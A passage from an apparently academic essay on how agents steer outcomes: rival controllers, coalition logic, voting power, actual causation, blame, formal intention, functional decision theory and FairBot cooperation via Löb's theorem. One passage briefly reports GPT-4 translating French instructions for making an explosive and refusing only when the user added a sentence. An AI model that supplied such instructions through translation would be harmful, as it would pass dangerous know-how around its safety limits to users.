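| 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

If B's output is held fixed, each degree of heating warms the room by one degree. If B readjusts, it cancels the first three degrees of heating, so they don't change the room's temperature. An experimenter who tried only small settings and gave B time to respond would wrongly conclude that the heater didn't work.

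In the reverse case, A has influence only if B readjusts. Suppose A's goal concerns its owner's income, not the temperature, and the owner sells B the electricity for the cooler. If B's setting is fixed, A cannot change that income. But if B responds to A's policy, raising the heater from 0 to 3 makes B raise its cooling from 2 to 5 and buy more electricity. The second algorithm of Kenton and colleagues fails to detect this kind of agent.

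Specifying that "B readjusts" gives a single answer in this room because there is only one equilibrium, but an example by Hammond and colleagues has several. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and a firm's hiring system can detect only whether the worker went to university. The worker gains 5 from getting a job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. If someone sends every worker to university and the firm knows this, it can't use degrees to identify hard workers. Its best policy is then to hire everyone, which gives the worker 3.5 on average.

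If the firm doesn't know, the result depends on the policy it already had. In some equilibria no worker goes to university, so the firm loses nothing by having a policy of rejecting graduates. If someone then sends a worker to university, that worker gets −1.5 on average. In other equilibria the same intervention gives the worker 3.5. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer such questions with a set of values, one for each equilibrium, or with the highest and lowest of them.

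Treating B's cooling as part of the surroundings, like a draught, avoids all this, but it gives the frozen baseline, which is accurate only while B doesn't respond. In an example about deterrence, *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) instead treats an adversary as a second agent who decides whether to launch an aggressive operation.

### What each controller can force

Forcing requires no baseline. To describe it, game theorists use an *effectivity function*, which lists the events that each group of players can guarantee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), effectivity functions began as a tool for studying how committees vote. In a game where everyone chooses independently and at the same time, a group can force an event X if

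the group has some joint choice such that, for every choice by the others, the outcome is in X

If A sets its heater to a, B can still put the room anywhere between 15 + a and 20 + a. A can force the temperature to be at least 20 by setting a = 5. But every setting leaves B a range of 5 degrees, so A cannot force exactly 25, or even a temperature between 23 and 25. B can force the temperature to be at most 20 by cooling at full power, but it cannot force exactly 18. Together they can force any temperature from 15 to 25.

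The two controllers can force exactly the same events. A could force "at most 20" by switching its heater off, and B could force "at least 20" by switching its cooler off. An effectivity function describes only what players can do, so it cannot show on its own that A is aiming for warmth.

*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) turned this idea into *coalition logic*, in which [C]φ means that group C can guarantee φ. For the room, [A](at least 20) and [B](at most 20) are true, [A](exactly 25) is false, and [A, B](exactly 25) is true.

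With the stronger heater, A can force "at least 22", while B can now force only "at most 22". The room settles at 22, the only temperature that satisfies both guarantees, just as it settled at 20 before. A would need a limit of 10 to force "at least 25". Even then, no fixed setting would guarantee exactly 25, because a setting of 10 gives anything from 25 to 30, depending on B. To guarantee exactly 25, A would have to measure B's setting, b, and respond with 5 + b.

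Game theorists distinguish these two abilities. A player is *α-effective* for an event if one choice guarantees it whatever the others do, and *β-effective* if, for each thing the others might do, the player has a reply that brings the event about. Forcing, as defined here, is α-effectivity. A real controller with a thermometer is often closer to β-effectivity, since it can correct for the other controller's cooling once the temperature starts to drop.

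Coalition logic describes what players could do, while *stit* logic (short for "seeing to it that") describes what their actual choices guarantee. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin use two versions of stit in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'*. In the *Chellas* version, an agent sees to it that something is true if the agent's present choice guarantees it whatever the others choose. The *deliberative* version also requires that it was not bound to be true anyway.

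When A heats at full power, it deliberatively sees to it that the room is at least 20 degrees. Neither controller alone sees to it that the room is exactly 20 degrees, though the two together do. The heater with the stuck switch meets only the Chellas condition, because with that heater in the room the temperature could never have been below 20.

In Herzig and colleagues' own example of a room, one agent controls the radiator and another controls the window. The first agent turns on the heating and orders the second to close the window. At the next step, the second agent's choice guarantees that the window closes. An agent can thus influence a result through another agent's choice, and Herzig and colleagues use their logic to define this kind of social influence.

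### Why rivals cannot both force incompatible events

Suppose A can force an event X, B can force an event Y, and no outcome belongs to both X and Y. Then A has a choice s that leads to X whatever B does, and B has a choice t that leads to Y whatever A does. If A chooses s and B chooses t, the outcome must belong to both X and Y. No such outcome exists, so A and B cannot both have these abilities.

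This is consistent with what happens in the room, because "at least 20" and "at most 20" are both true at exactly 20 degrees. It also implies that B cannot force "below 20", since A can force "at least 20".

Mishra and colleagues use causal games to represent *commitment*, in which a player gains an advantage by fixing a policy before the game begins. The guarantees also limit what either controller could gain this way. No policy B could commit to would get the room below 20, because A can always respond with full heating, and likewise no commitment by A would get it above 20.

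The proof assumes that the agents are independent, meaning that any choice open to A can occur together with any choice open to B. Stit logic normally makes the same assumption. Suppose instead that the room has one socket, which only one controller can use at a time. Each controller can then force an event that is incompatible with the other's. If A plugs in its heater, the room ends up above 20 whatever B does at the same time, and if B plugs in its cooler, the room ends up below 20 whatever A does.

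*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) develops a logic for games without this assumption. It also drops the assumptions that every group always has something it can do and that everyone's choices together determine a single outcome. The proof only requires that the two choices together lead to at least one outcome.

However, the socket example leaves out what happens when both controllers try to use the socket. If the model includes these attempts and a rule for resolving them, such as "A gets the socket if both try", the agents are independent again. Under that rule, A can force a temperature above 20, but B cannot force one below 20.

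### Games that one side can always win

The proof shows that *at most* one of two rivals can force the result it wants. Trim's claim requires that neither can, but in many games one player can, no matter how evenly matched the two are.

Suppose A and B share one dial, which starts at 20. They take turns moving it up or down by one degree, with A going first, and the game ends after five moves. A wins if the dial ends above 20, and B wins otherwise. A can force a win by always moving the dial up, because A has three moves and B has only two. If the game lasts six moves, B can force a win by always moving the dial down. The players have the same skill and the same kinds of moves in both versions, so only the length of the game determines who can force a win.

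This is an instance of a general result associated with the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913. If a two-player game is finite, has no chance moves, always ends in a win for one player, and lets both players see everything that has happened, then one of them can force a win. Game theorists call a game *determined* when one player can force a win.

The proof works backwards from the end. Every final position is a win for one of the players. In a position one move from the end, the player to move either has a winning move or has only losing moves, so one of the players can force a win. The same reasoning applies to each earlier position, back to the start. If draws are possible, as in chess, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

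When choices are hidden or simultaneous, however, sometimes neither player can force a win. In *matching pennies*, two players each place a coin without seeing the other's. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ, so every choice loses to one of the opponent's choices. But a player who tosses the coin instead of choosing a side wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. Since both players can guarantee even odds this way, neither can guarantee better.

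The choice of baseline also matters in matching pennies, but there a player's choice affects the chance of winning only when the opponent readjusts, whereas A's effect in the room was larger with B frozen. If the opponent is tossing a coin, the player wins half of the time with either heads or tails. If the opponent can adapt, a player who always shows heads will soon lose every time, and tossing a coin instead raises the chance of winning from 0 to 1/2.

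### Whether partial success counts as steering

Forcing is attractive as a test of steering because it needs no baseline and two rivals can never force incompatible results. But it requires the result to hold whatever the others do, however unlikely their actions are. A driver going home cannot force a safe arrival, since another driver could swerve into the car, and it would be odd to conclude that the driver isn't steering toward that outcome.

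The test also misses large differences between players who cannot force anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia's main example is the council of the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes. No country could pass or block a proposal alone, so France and Luxembourg were equally powerless by this test.

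France's votes could decide the outcome, for example when only Germany and Italy were also in favour. Luxembourg's single vote never could, because the other countries' votes always added up to an even number, and adding one to an even number below 12 cannot make 12.

One response is to treat forcing as a matter of degree. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) extends effectivity functions beyond yes and no, using a logic in which statements can be partly true. In the room, one could score each temperature by how close it is to A's target and ask what score A can guarantee. If 15 degrees scores 0 and 25 scores 1, A can guarantee 0.5, because it can force "at least 20". With the stronger heater, it can guarantee 0.7.

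If A uses a fixed setting, the guaranteed score rises steadily to 0.75 at a heater limit of 7.5. A stronger heater doesn't raise it further, because a higher setting could overheat the room if B cooled less. If A can see B's setting and respond to it, the score keeps rising to 1 at a limit of 10. Neither pattern gives a natural threshold for "especially competent influence".

Under the working definition, partial success can count as steering, but only with a suitable target set. If A's target set contains only 25 degrees, A doesn't make that outcome more likely, because the room never reaches 25 while B is present, with or without A. But A's behaviour also favours warmer temperatures over cooler ones, up to 25, so its target set can instead be "above 18". The room is certain to be above 18 with A present and would not be without A, whether B's cooler stays at 5 or B readjusts. Likewise,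 the room is below 25 only because of B. Both controllers therefore steer in the working sense while failing to reach their targets, so the verdict on Trim's claim is the same as for Jones and his neighbour.

Even if partial success counts, some efforts don't. If A's heater had a limit of 3, A would run it at full power, B would cool at full power, and the room would be at 18. If someone removed A for good, B would turn its cooler down to 2, and the room would still be at 18. A would respond to the temperature just as it does with a stronger heater, but its only lasting effect would be to make B use more electricity.

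## A unanimous vote: a shared goal and no decisive member

People who share a goal can each have no effect on the outcome, whereas the two heating controllers each changed the temperature while working against each other. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all want a motion to pass and vote for it, and it needs two votes. If any one of them had voted against it, it would still have passed 2–1. With the other two votes fixed, setting Ann's vote from outside doesn't change the result, so she has no causal influence on it. The same is true of Ben and Cara, even though the motion passed only because the three of them voted for it.

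A result like this is *overdetermined*, meaning it has more causes than were necessary to produce it. The simplest causal test, the *but-for* test that courts use, counts an act as a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. No single vote in a 3–0 result passes this test.

### The chance of being decisive

Before the vote, Ann may not know what the others will do. If Ben and Cara each toss a coin, the motion passes with probability 3/4 if she votes yes and 1/4 if she votes no. Her influence is the difference, 1/2, which is also the probability that exactly one of the others votes yes, in which case her vote decides the outcome. In the 1960s, the lawyer John Banzhaf used this probability to measure voting power. By this measure, Luxembourg had no voting power in the old European council.

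With eleven voters and a simple majority, a voter is decisive when the other ten split evenly, which has probability 252/1024, or about 0.25.

The coins are a reasonable assumption when designing a voting rule without knowing which motions will come up, but a poor description of three people who agree. If Ben and Cara each vote yes independently with probability p, Ann is decisive with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0.18 if p is 0.9, and 0 if both are certain to vote yes. It is also 0 if Ben and Cara toss a single coin and vote the same way.

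### Which votes caused the result

Once everyone has voted, one can ask which votes caused this particular result. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an influential definition of *actual causation* for such cases. A fact is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

- The fact and the event both occurred.
- With some other variables held at suitable values, changing the fact would have prevented the event.
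- No smaller part of the fact meets the first two conditions.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares the three versions of the definition, which differ in the values they count as suitable. The original version allows values that the other variables never had, provided that the event would still have occurred with the suspected cause in place. If Ben had voted no, Ann's vote would have decided the outcome. Her actual vote was therefore a cause under this version, and so were the other two votes.

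Halpern's modified version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Ann's vote alone is therefore not a cause, because the motion would still pass with Ben's and Cara's votes. But any two of the three votes together are a cause, so every vote is part of a cause. In an 11–0 vote, every set of six votes is a cause, so there are 462 causes.

Holding variables at their real values is useful when one potential cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because her rock breaks the bottle whatever he does. None of the three votes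 took effect before the others could.

The original version can give a strange result that the modified version avoids. Suppose that candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate, C, is on the ballot and gets no votes, the two people who voted for B become causes of A's victory. This is because if eight of A's supporters had switched to C, A would have led C by 9 to 8, and if one of B's supporters had then also switched to C, A would only have tied.

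The modified version still depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the model also records who carried the motion: Ann and Ben alone, Ann and Cara alone, Ben and Cara alone, or all three. Only the last is true. If we hold the first three at "false" and change Ann's vote, nobody is left to carry the motion and it fails, so Ann's vote is now a cause by itself. Halpern makes the same change to a model of a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist both started, and defends the result. Someone who includes such variables presumably cares how the event came about as well as whether it did.

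### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original version into a number. The *degree of responsibility* of a vote for a result is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the vote decisive. If the vote is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. At 3–0, one other person has to switch before Ann's vote matters, so k is 1 and her responsibility is 1/2. At 2–1, both majority voters are already decisive and have responsibility 1, while the person who voted no has 0.

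| Vote | Chance of being decisive if the others toss coins | Would one switch by a majority voter change the result? | Responsibility of each majority voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.50 | no | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 2–1 | 0.50 | yes | 1 | 2 |
| 11–0 | 0.25 | no | 1/6 | 1.8 |
| 6–5 | 0.25 | yes | 1 | 6 |

Ann gets 1/2 both before and after a 3–0 vote only by coincidence, because the first number is a probability that depends on the voting rule and the second depends on how the vote turned out. Responsibility is closer to a measure of redundancy than to a share or a probability. The totals show that it isn't a share of anything, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that it does not behave like a probability. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check how well a system tolerates faults, since the failure of a component with responsibility 1 would change the outcome.

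The number also has the original version's problem with third candidates. In the 17–2 election, each of B's supporters would have responsibility 1/9 for A's victory, almost as much as the 1/8 for each person who voted for A.

The definition of responsibility applies when all the facts are known. For someone who has to act without knowing them, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the person's expected responsibility. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the rest have 0, but each has blame 1/10. If the motion is bad and Ben and Cara toss coins, Ann's blame for its passing is 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8. If she is certain they will both vote yes, her blame is 1/2.

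*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a different measure. Its *degree of blameworthiness* is how much a person's action raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative, reduced if the alternative would have been burdensome. Ann's blameworthiness is 1/2 if Ben and Cara toss coins to decide their votes, but 0 if she is certain that both will vote as she does. In a similar example from the paper, a man votes for a candidate whom the army plans to install even if the candidate loses. If the army is certain to succeed, the man's blameworthiness is also 0, because his vote cannot change the outcome.

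Every member of a group can have this excuse at once. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten people overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too, and his blameworthiness is close to 0. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate blameworthiness for the group first, by comparing what happened with what the group could have achieved by coordinating. The harder it is to coordinate, the less blame the group has, so fishermen without a common language would have very little. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, the same average over orders of arrival that gave each heating controller its share.

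No single voter could have stopped the bad motion, but any two could have. If coordinating costs nothing, each pair and the whole group have blameworthiness 1, and each member's share is 1/3. If coordinating is costly enough to halve each pair's blameworthiness, each member's share falls to 1/6. Unlike the degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to the group's total.

A voting rule could avoid shared responsibility only by giving one person the decision. Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that when two agents make a decision, responsibility is undivided only if one of them is a dictator. When there are more than two, it is undivided only if they elect someone who then decides alone.

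### Whether the voters respond to the result

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara vote by pressing a green button for yes or a red one for no. An electrician swaps the connections on all three desks, so that green now means no, and tells everyone. A voter who wants the motion to pass would normally switch to red, while one who just likes green would not. The voters who switch seem to be consequence-dependent.

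But a voter who is certain of the result has no strict reason to switch. Ann's choice of button affects the result only if exactly one of the others votes yes. If Ben and Cara both switch to red, the motion passes whatever she does, and if neither switches, it fails. As long as she is sure they will press the same button, green and red are equally good for her, before and after the electrician's visit.

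A little doubt changes this. If Ann thinks Ben and Cara will each independently press the right button with probability 0.99, pressing red herself raises the chance of success by 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02.

Kenton and colleagues assume in their adaptation test that agents always choose a best policy. If Ann is certain of the result and keeps pressing green, she still meets this assumption, because no other choice would be better. An experimenter who held the other two votes at yes could therefore wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about the motion. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by making Ann's vote decisive, for example by fixing Ben's vote at yes and Cara's at no and telling Ann. She then has to press the right button for the motion to pass. Even then, the algorithm that groups decisions into agents would report one agent instead of three, because the voters share a goal.

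The lack of a strict reason can also make the whole group fail. If all three keep pressing green after the swap, they defeat a motion they all support. This is a Nash equilibrium because none of them could have saved the motion alone. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) calls the concept effectively useless for voting, since almost any result is an equilibrium, even one where everyone votes for their worst candidate. It describes two small changes to the voters' preferences that remove many of these equilibria.

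*Truth-biased* voters get a tiny benefit from voting for what they prefer, and do so unless another vote would strictly improve the result. With this bias, Ann would switch to red even if she were certain of the result. But she would be responding to how the desk records her vote, not to whether the motion passes. If the rules changed so that two yes votes defeated the motion, three truth-biased voters might all keep voting yes, since none of them could make it pass by switching alone. Swapping the buttons therefore does not distinguish a voter who wants the motion to pass from one who wants to be on record as supporting it, just as the green lawn did not show whether Jones wanted green grass or the hiss of the spray.

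*Lazy* voters find voting a slight burden and stay at home if they can't affect the result. If Ann is sure the other two will vote for the motion, she stays at home. Ben and Cara are then both decisive, so they both have a reason to vote. A 3–0 result is therefore not an equilibrium among lazy voters who can predict one another, but 2–0 is. So is 0–0, because one vote can't pass the motion.

### What each voter intended

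Influence measures what a vote would change, but not which of its effects the voter cared about. Formal definitions of intention are meant to identify those effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. His fire has causal influence on both the payout and the car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if the money were guaranteed anyway, but he would still want to if the car's destruction were guaranteed, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

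In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, a person who chooses an action intends to affect a set of variables if some alternative action would be at least as good once those variables were fixed at the values the chosen action gives them. The set must be minimal, meaning that fixing only some of its variables would not be enough. The person intends a particular value if it is the best of those the action might produce.

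Suppose that Ann cares only about getting the motion passed, and Ben and Cara each decide their vote by tossing a coin. The motion passes with probability 3/4 if Ann votes yes and 1/4 if she votes no. If the result were fixed at whatever her yes vote would produce, the motion would pass with probability 3/4 even if she voted no. She therefore intends to affect the result, and since passing is the better result, she intends the motion to pass.

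The minimal set can contain more than one variable. Suppose Ann also gets a small benefit from being on record as a supporter. She would then vote yes even if the motion were guaranteed to pass, so checking only whether she would still vote yes wrongly suggests that she doesn't intend it to pass. Voting no becomes as good for her as voting yes only when both the result and her recorded vote are fixed, so she intends both.

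Ward and colleagues use almost the same test but apply it separately to each set of circumstances. If the motion were guaranteed to pass when exactly one of the others votes yes, Ann's voting no would succeed with probability 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, the same as voting yes. Guaranteeing it when both others vote yes would add nothing, because it passes then anyway. Ann therefore intentionally causes the motion to pass in a 2–1 vote where she is in the majority, but not in a 3–0 vote. Ward and colleagues prove that agents never intentionally cause an outcome that, in their own model, would have been the same whatever they did.

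This rule makes sense in the example it was designed for. A video app recommends programmes to increase the time people spend watching, and some people fall asleep with the app on. The app's choice of programme can't make anyone fall asleep, so the app didn't intentionally cause the hours it gains this way. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, however, those can be the only hours it intended, if a sleeping viewer is the best possible result for the app.

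After a 3–0 vote, however, the rule implies that nobody intentionally caused the motion to pass, even though all three voted for it because they wanted it to pass. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition better fits how people would ordinarily describe the vote, which is that the three intended to pass the motion. Ward and colleagues' definition is better for judging whether Ann herself brought about the result on purpose.

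If a voter was certain of a 3–0 result, both definitions imply that she intended nothing by her vote, which seems odd. Voting no would have been just as good for her without fixing anything, so the minimal set is empty. If she also wanted to be on record, the definitions imply that she intended only that.

Whether a person intends an outcome also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop, where hitting one man stops it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death, whereas if a single variable covers both, the person intends the death.

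Ward and colleagues also propose testing for intent purely from behaviour, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They apply the test to programs trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a coin usually lies at the far end of the level. One program kept running to the end when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed its route, so it did intend to get the coin.

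Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches their original definition if the agent is optimal under every intervention and departs from its default behaviour only for a strict gain. A lazy voter who is unsure how the others will vote meets the second condition, because she stays at home once the motion is guaranteed to pass. A voter who keeps voting out of habit doesn't meet it, so the test misses her intention. The test can also attribute intentions that may not exist. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to the explosive.

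### Whether the group steers

If we treat the three voters as one agent, that agent has influence over the outcome, because together they could have defeated the motion. Any two of them could have done so too. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) connects this ability to actual causation. It shows how to turn a causal model into a game in which any group that actually caused an outcome had a strategy to prevent it, as long as everyone else acted as the model prescribes. In a 3–0 vote, each pair of voters is such a group.

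But being able to change the result doesn't make a group an agent. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues say a theory of agency should explain when a system of agents becomes a "meta-agent", such as an organisation. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Under this definition, the group needs no leader, and its members don't have to share a goal or think of themselves as a group. Many philosophers require more, such as shared intentions.

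Jørgensen and colleagues make this precise with *causal abstraction*, which specifies when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. Kenton and colleagues had accepted both a two-agent and a one-agent model of the actor and critic in reinforcement learning. Jørgensen and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues did not argue for the one-agent model, and justify it as a valid abstraction of the two-agent model. Anything behaves optimally for a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. To rule out this trivial kind of agency, they require an agent's behaviour to differ between at least two situations.

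The three voters can press their buttons in eight combinations. With the original wiring, the motion passes in the four with at least two greens. After the electrician's visit, it passes in the other four. Every combination that used to succeed now fails, so the group as a whole has a strict reason to change what it does, even when no individual member has one.

If the voters do switch, the group steers in the working sense, because its behaviour depends on the result, and the motion passes with the group's votes and fails without them. The group can also force the motion to pass. None of this requires a decisive member, but the members need some reason to switch, such as a slight doubt about the others, a wish to be on record or an agreement to press red. If each of the three voters is sure that the other two will stick with green, all three may press green. The motion then fails by three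 votes to none, although each voter is making a best response and only the group as a whole is not.

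## Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

Two copies of a deterministic program return the same output when given the same input, even if they run in separate buildings with no connection between them. This means neither copy can switch its choice alone, whereas each of the three voters could switch to red alone but could not save the motion by doing so. Although neither copy's choice affects the other's, people disagree about whether a copy that takes into account that their outputs match has any control over what the other one does.

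### The twins and the two boxes

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the players are perfect psychological twins who know that they reason alike, but choose in separate rooms and can't communicate. The clearest example of such twins is two copies of one program with identical inputs.

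| This copy | The other copy | This copy gets | The other copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| cooperates | defects | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| defects | cooperates | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| defects | defects | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A copy that follows causal decision theory treats the other copy's choice as fixed, because its own act can't change that choice. Defecting then earns it $1,000 more, whatever the other copy chooses. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

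A copy that follows evidential decision theory cooperates. Cooperating is conclusive evidence that the other copy cooperates too, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000, while defecting is worth only $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, which ranks the possible outputs of the decision procedure. Both copies run that procedure, so they would either both cooperate or both defect. The copy cooperates because mutual cooperation has the better outcome.

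Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure as the twin dilemma. A player can take a closed box, or take both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if they expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth $11,000, so an evidential theorist takes only the closed box. A causal theorist takes both, because they contain $1,000 more than the closed box alone, whether or not it is empty. A functional theorist takes only the closed box, because the predictor relied on an accurate model of the player's decision procedure. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the twin dilemma is a Newcomb problem in which the twin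 replaces the predictor.

Functional and evidential theorists disagree in other cases. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential theorist avoids smoking because it would be a sign of the lesion. Causal and functional theorists smoke, since the lesion doesn't depend on any prediction of what they decide.

With V for the payoff and a for the option under consideration, the three theories maximise different averages:

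- evidential: E[V | act = a]
- causal: E[V | do(act = a)]
- functional: E[V | do(output of the decision procedure = a)]

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a vote. Ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 only if all ten do. Causal decision theorists stay at home unless they expect the other nine to vote. Functional decision theorists vote if they know that the others reason the same way.

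### Dependence on a shared function

The functional formula intervenes on a mathematical fact, the output of a procedure, instead of a physical event. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function.

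Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator shows would write something else if the display were different. Coincidental similarity is not dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two calculators don't need a common cause, such as a shared design, to agree, because humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently and their calculators would still agree. They take no position on what kind of thing a function is.

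A deterministic procedure has only one possible output for a given input, so asking what would happen if it returned something else is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such questions, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. Their formula works if someone supplies a graph of what depends on the procedure's output. Causal modellers have methods for inferring causal graphs from observations and experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for logical dependence and consider this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

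### How two FairBots cooperate

Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma is a program that receives the other's source code before choosing. One simple program cooperates only if the two codes are identical. No opponent can exploit it, but it is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding an irrelevant comment to one copy, which makes the other defect. A more flexible program could run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs do this, neither ever finishes, because each has to run the other running it, and so on without end.

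*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids both problems with a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If there is one, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express statements about programs if the programs are encoded as numbers.

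As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. If □φ means "PA has a proof of φ", the theorem states:

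if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ

The condition looks weak, since it seems to require only that a proof of φ would be trustworthy. The argument for the theorem uses a self-referring sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Logicians know how to construct such sentences.

1. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ.
2. If PA proves ψ, it also proves "if ψ is provable, then φ". It can check its own proof of ψ, so it proves that ψ is provable, and therefore proves φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
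3. Steps 1 and 2 together give □ψ → φ.
4. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ.
5. PA can therefore prove □ψ, and step 3 then gives φ.

Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The two FairBots may have different code.

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if it can prove that FairBot 2 does, so PA proves □B → A. For the same reason, it proves □A → B.
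2. If both A and B are provable, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce the proof.

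The programs cooperate because their rule requires a proof of cooperation. Suppose two other programs cooperate by default and defect only if they can prove that the opponent defects. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both defect, so they do worse against each other than the first pair does, even though they cooperate by default.

FairBot as described searches through infinitely many proofs. A practical version could check only proofs up to some maximum length, and it would still cooperate with itself if the limit were high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends Löb's theorem to programs limited in this way.

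Programs can also avoid the endless regress by using chance. Suppose a program cooperates with probability 1%, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. If two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred steps on average, and every program in the chain cooperates. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers whether different kinds of robust cooperators cooperate with each other. Löb's theorem shows that FairBot and this randomising program do. If FairBot can prove that the randomiser is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and the randomiser then cooperates whether or not it copies FairBot. So if the randomiser is provably certain to cooperate, it is certain to cooperate. By the theorem, its certain cooperation is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

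Two FairBots also form a *program equilibrium*, which means that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this result again in an appendix. With the twins' payoffs, a program that replaces one FairBot gets at most $1,000 if it defects, because the other FairBot won't cooperate with it. If it cooperates, it gets at most $1,000,000, which the original FairBot already gets.

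### A program that checks whether defection would matter

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn $1,000 more. Barasz and colleagues therefore describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row, in thousands of dollars.

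| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1,001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
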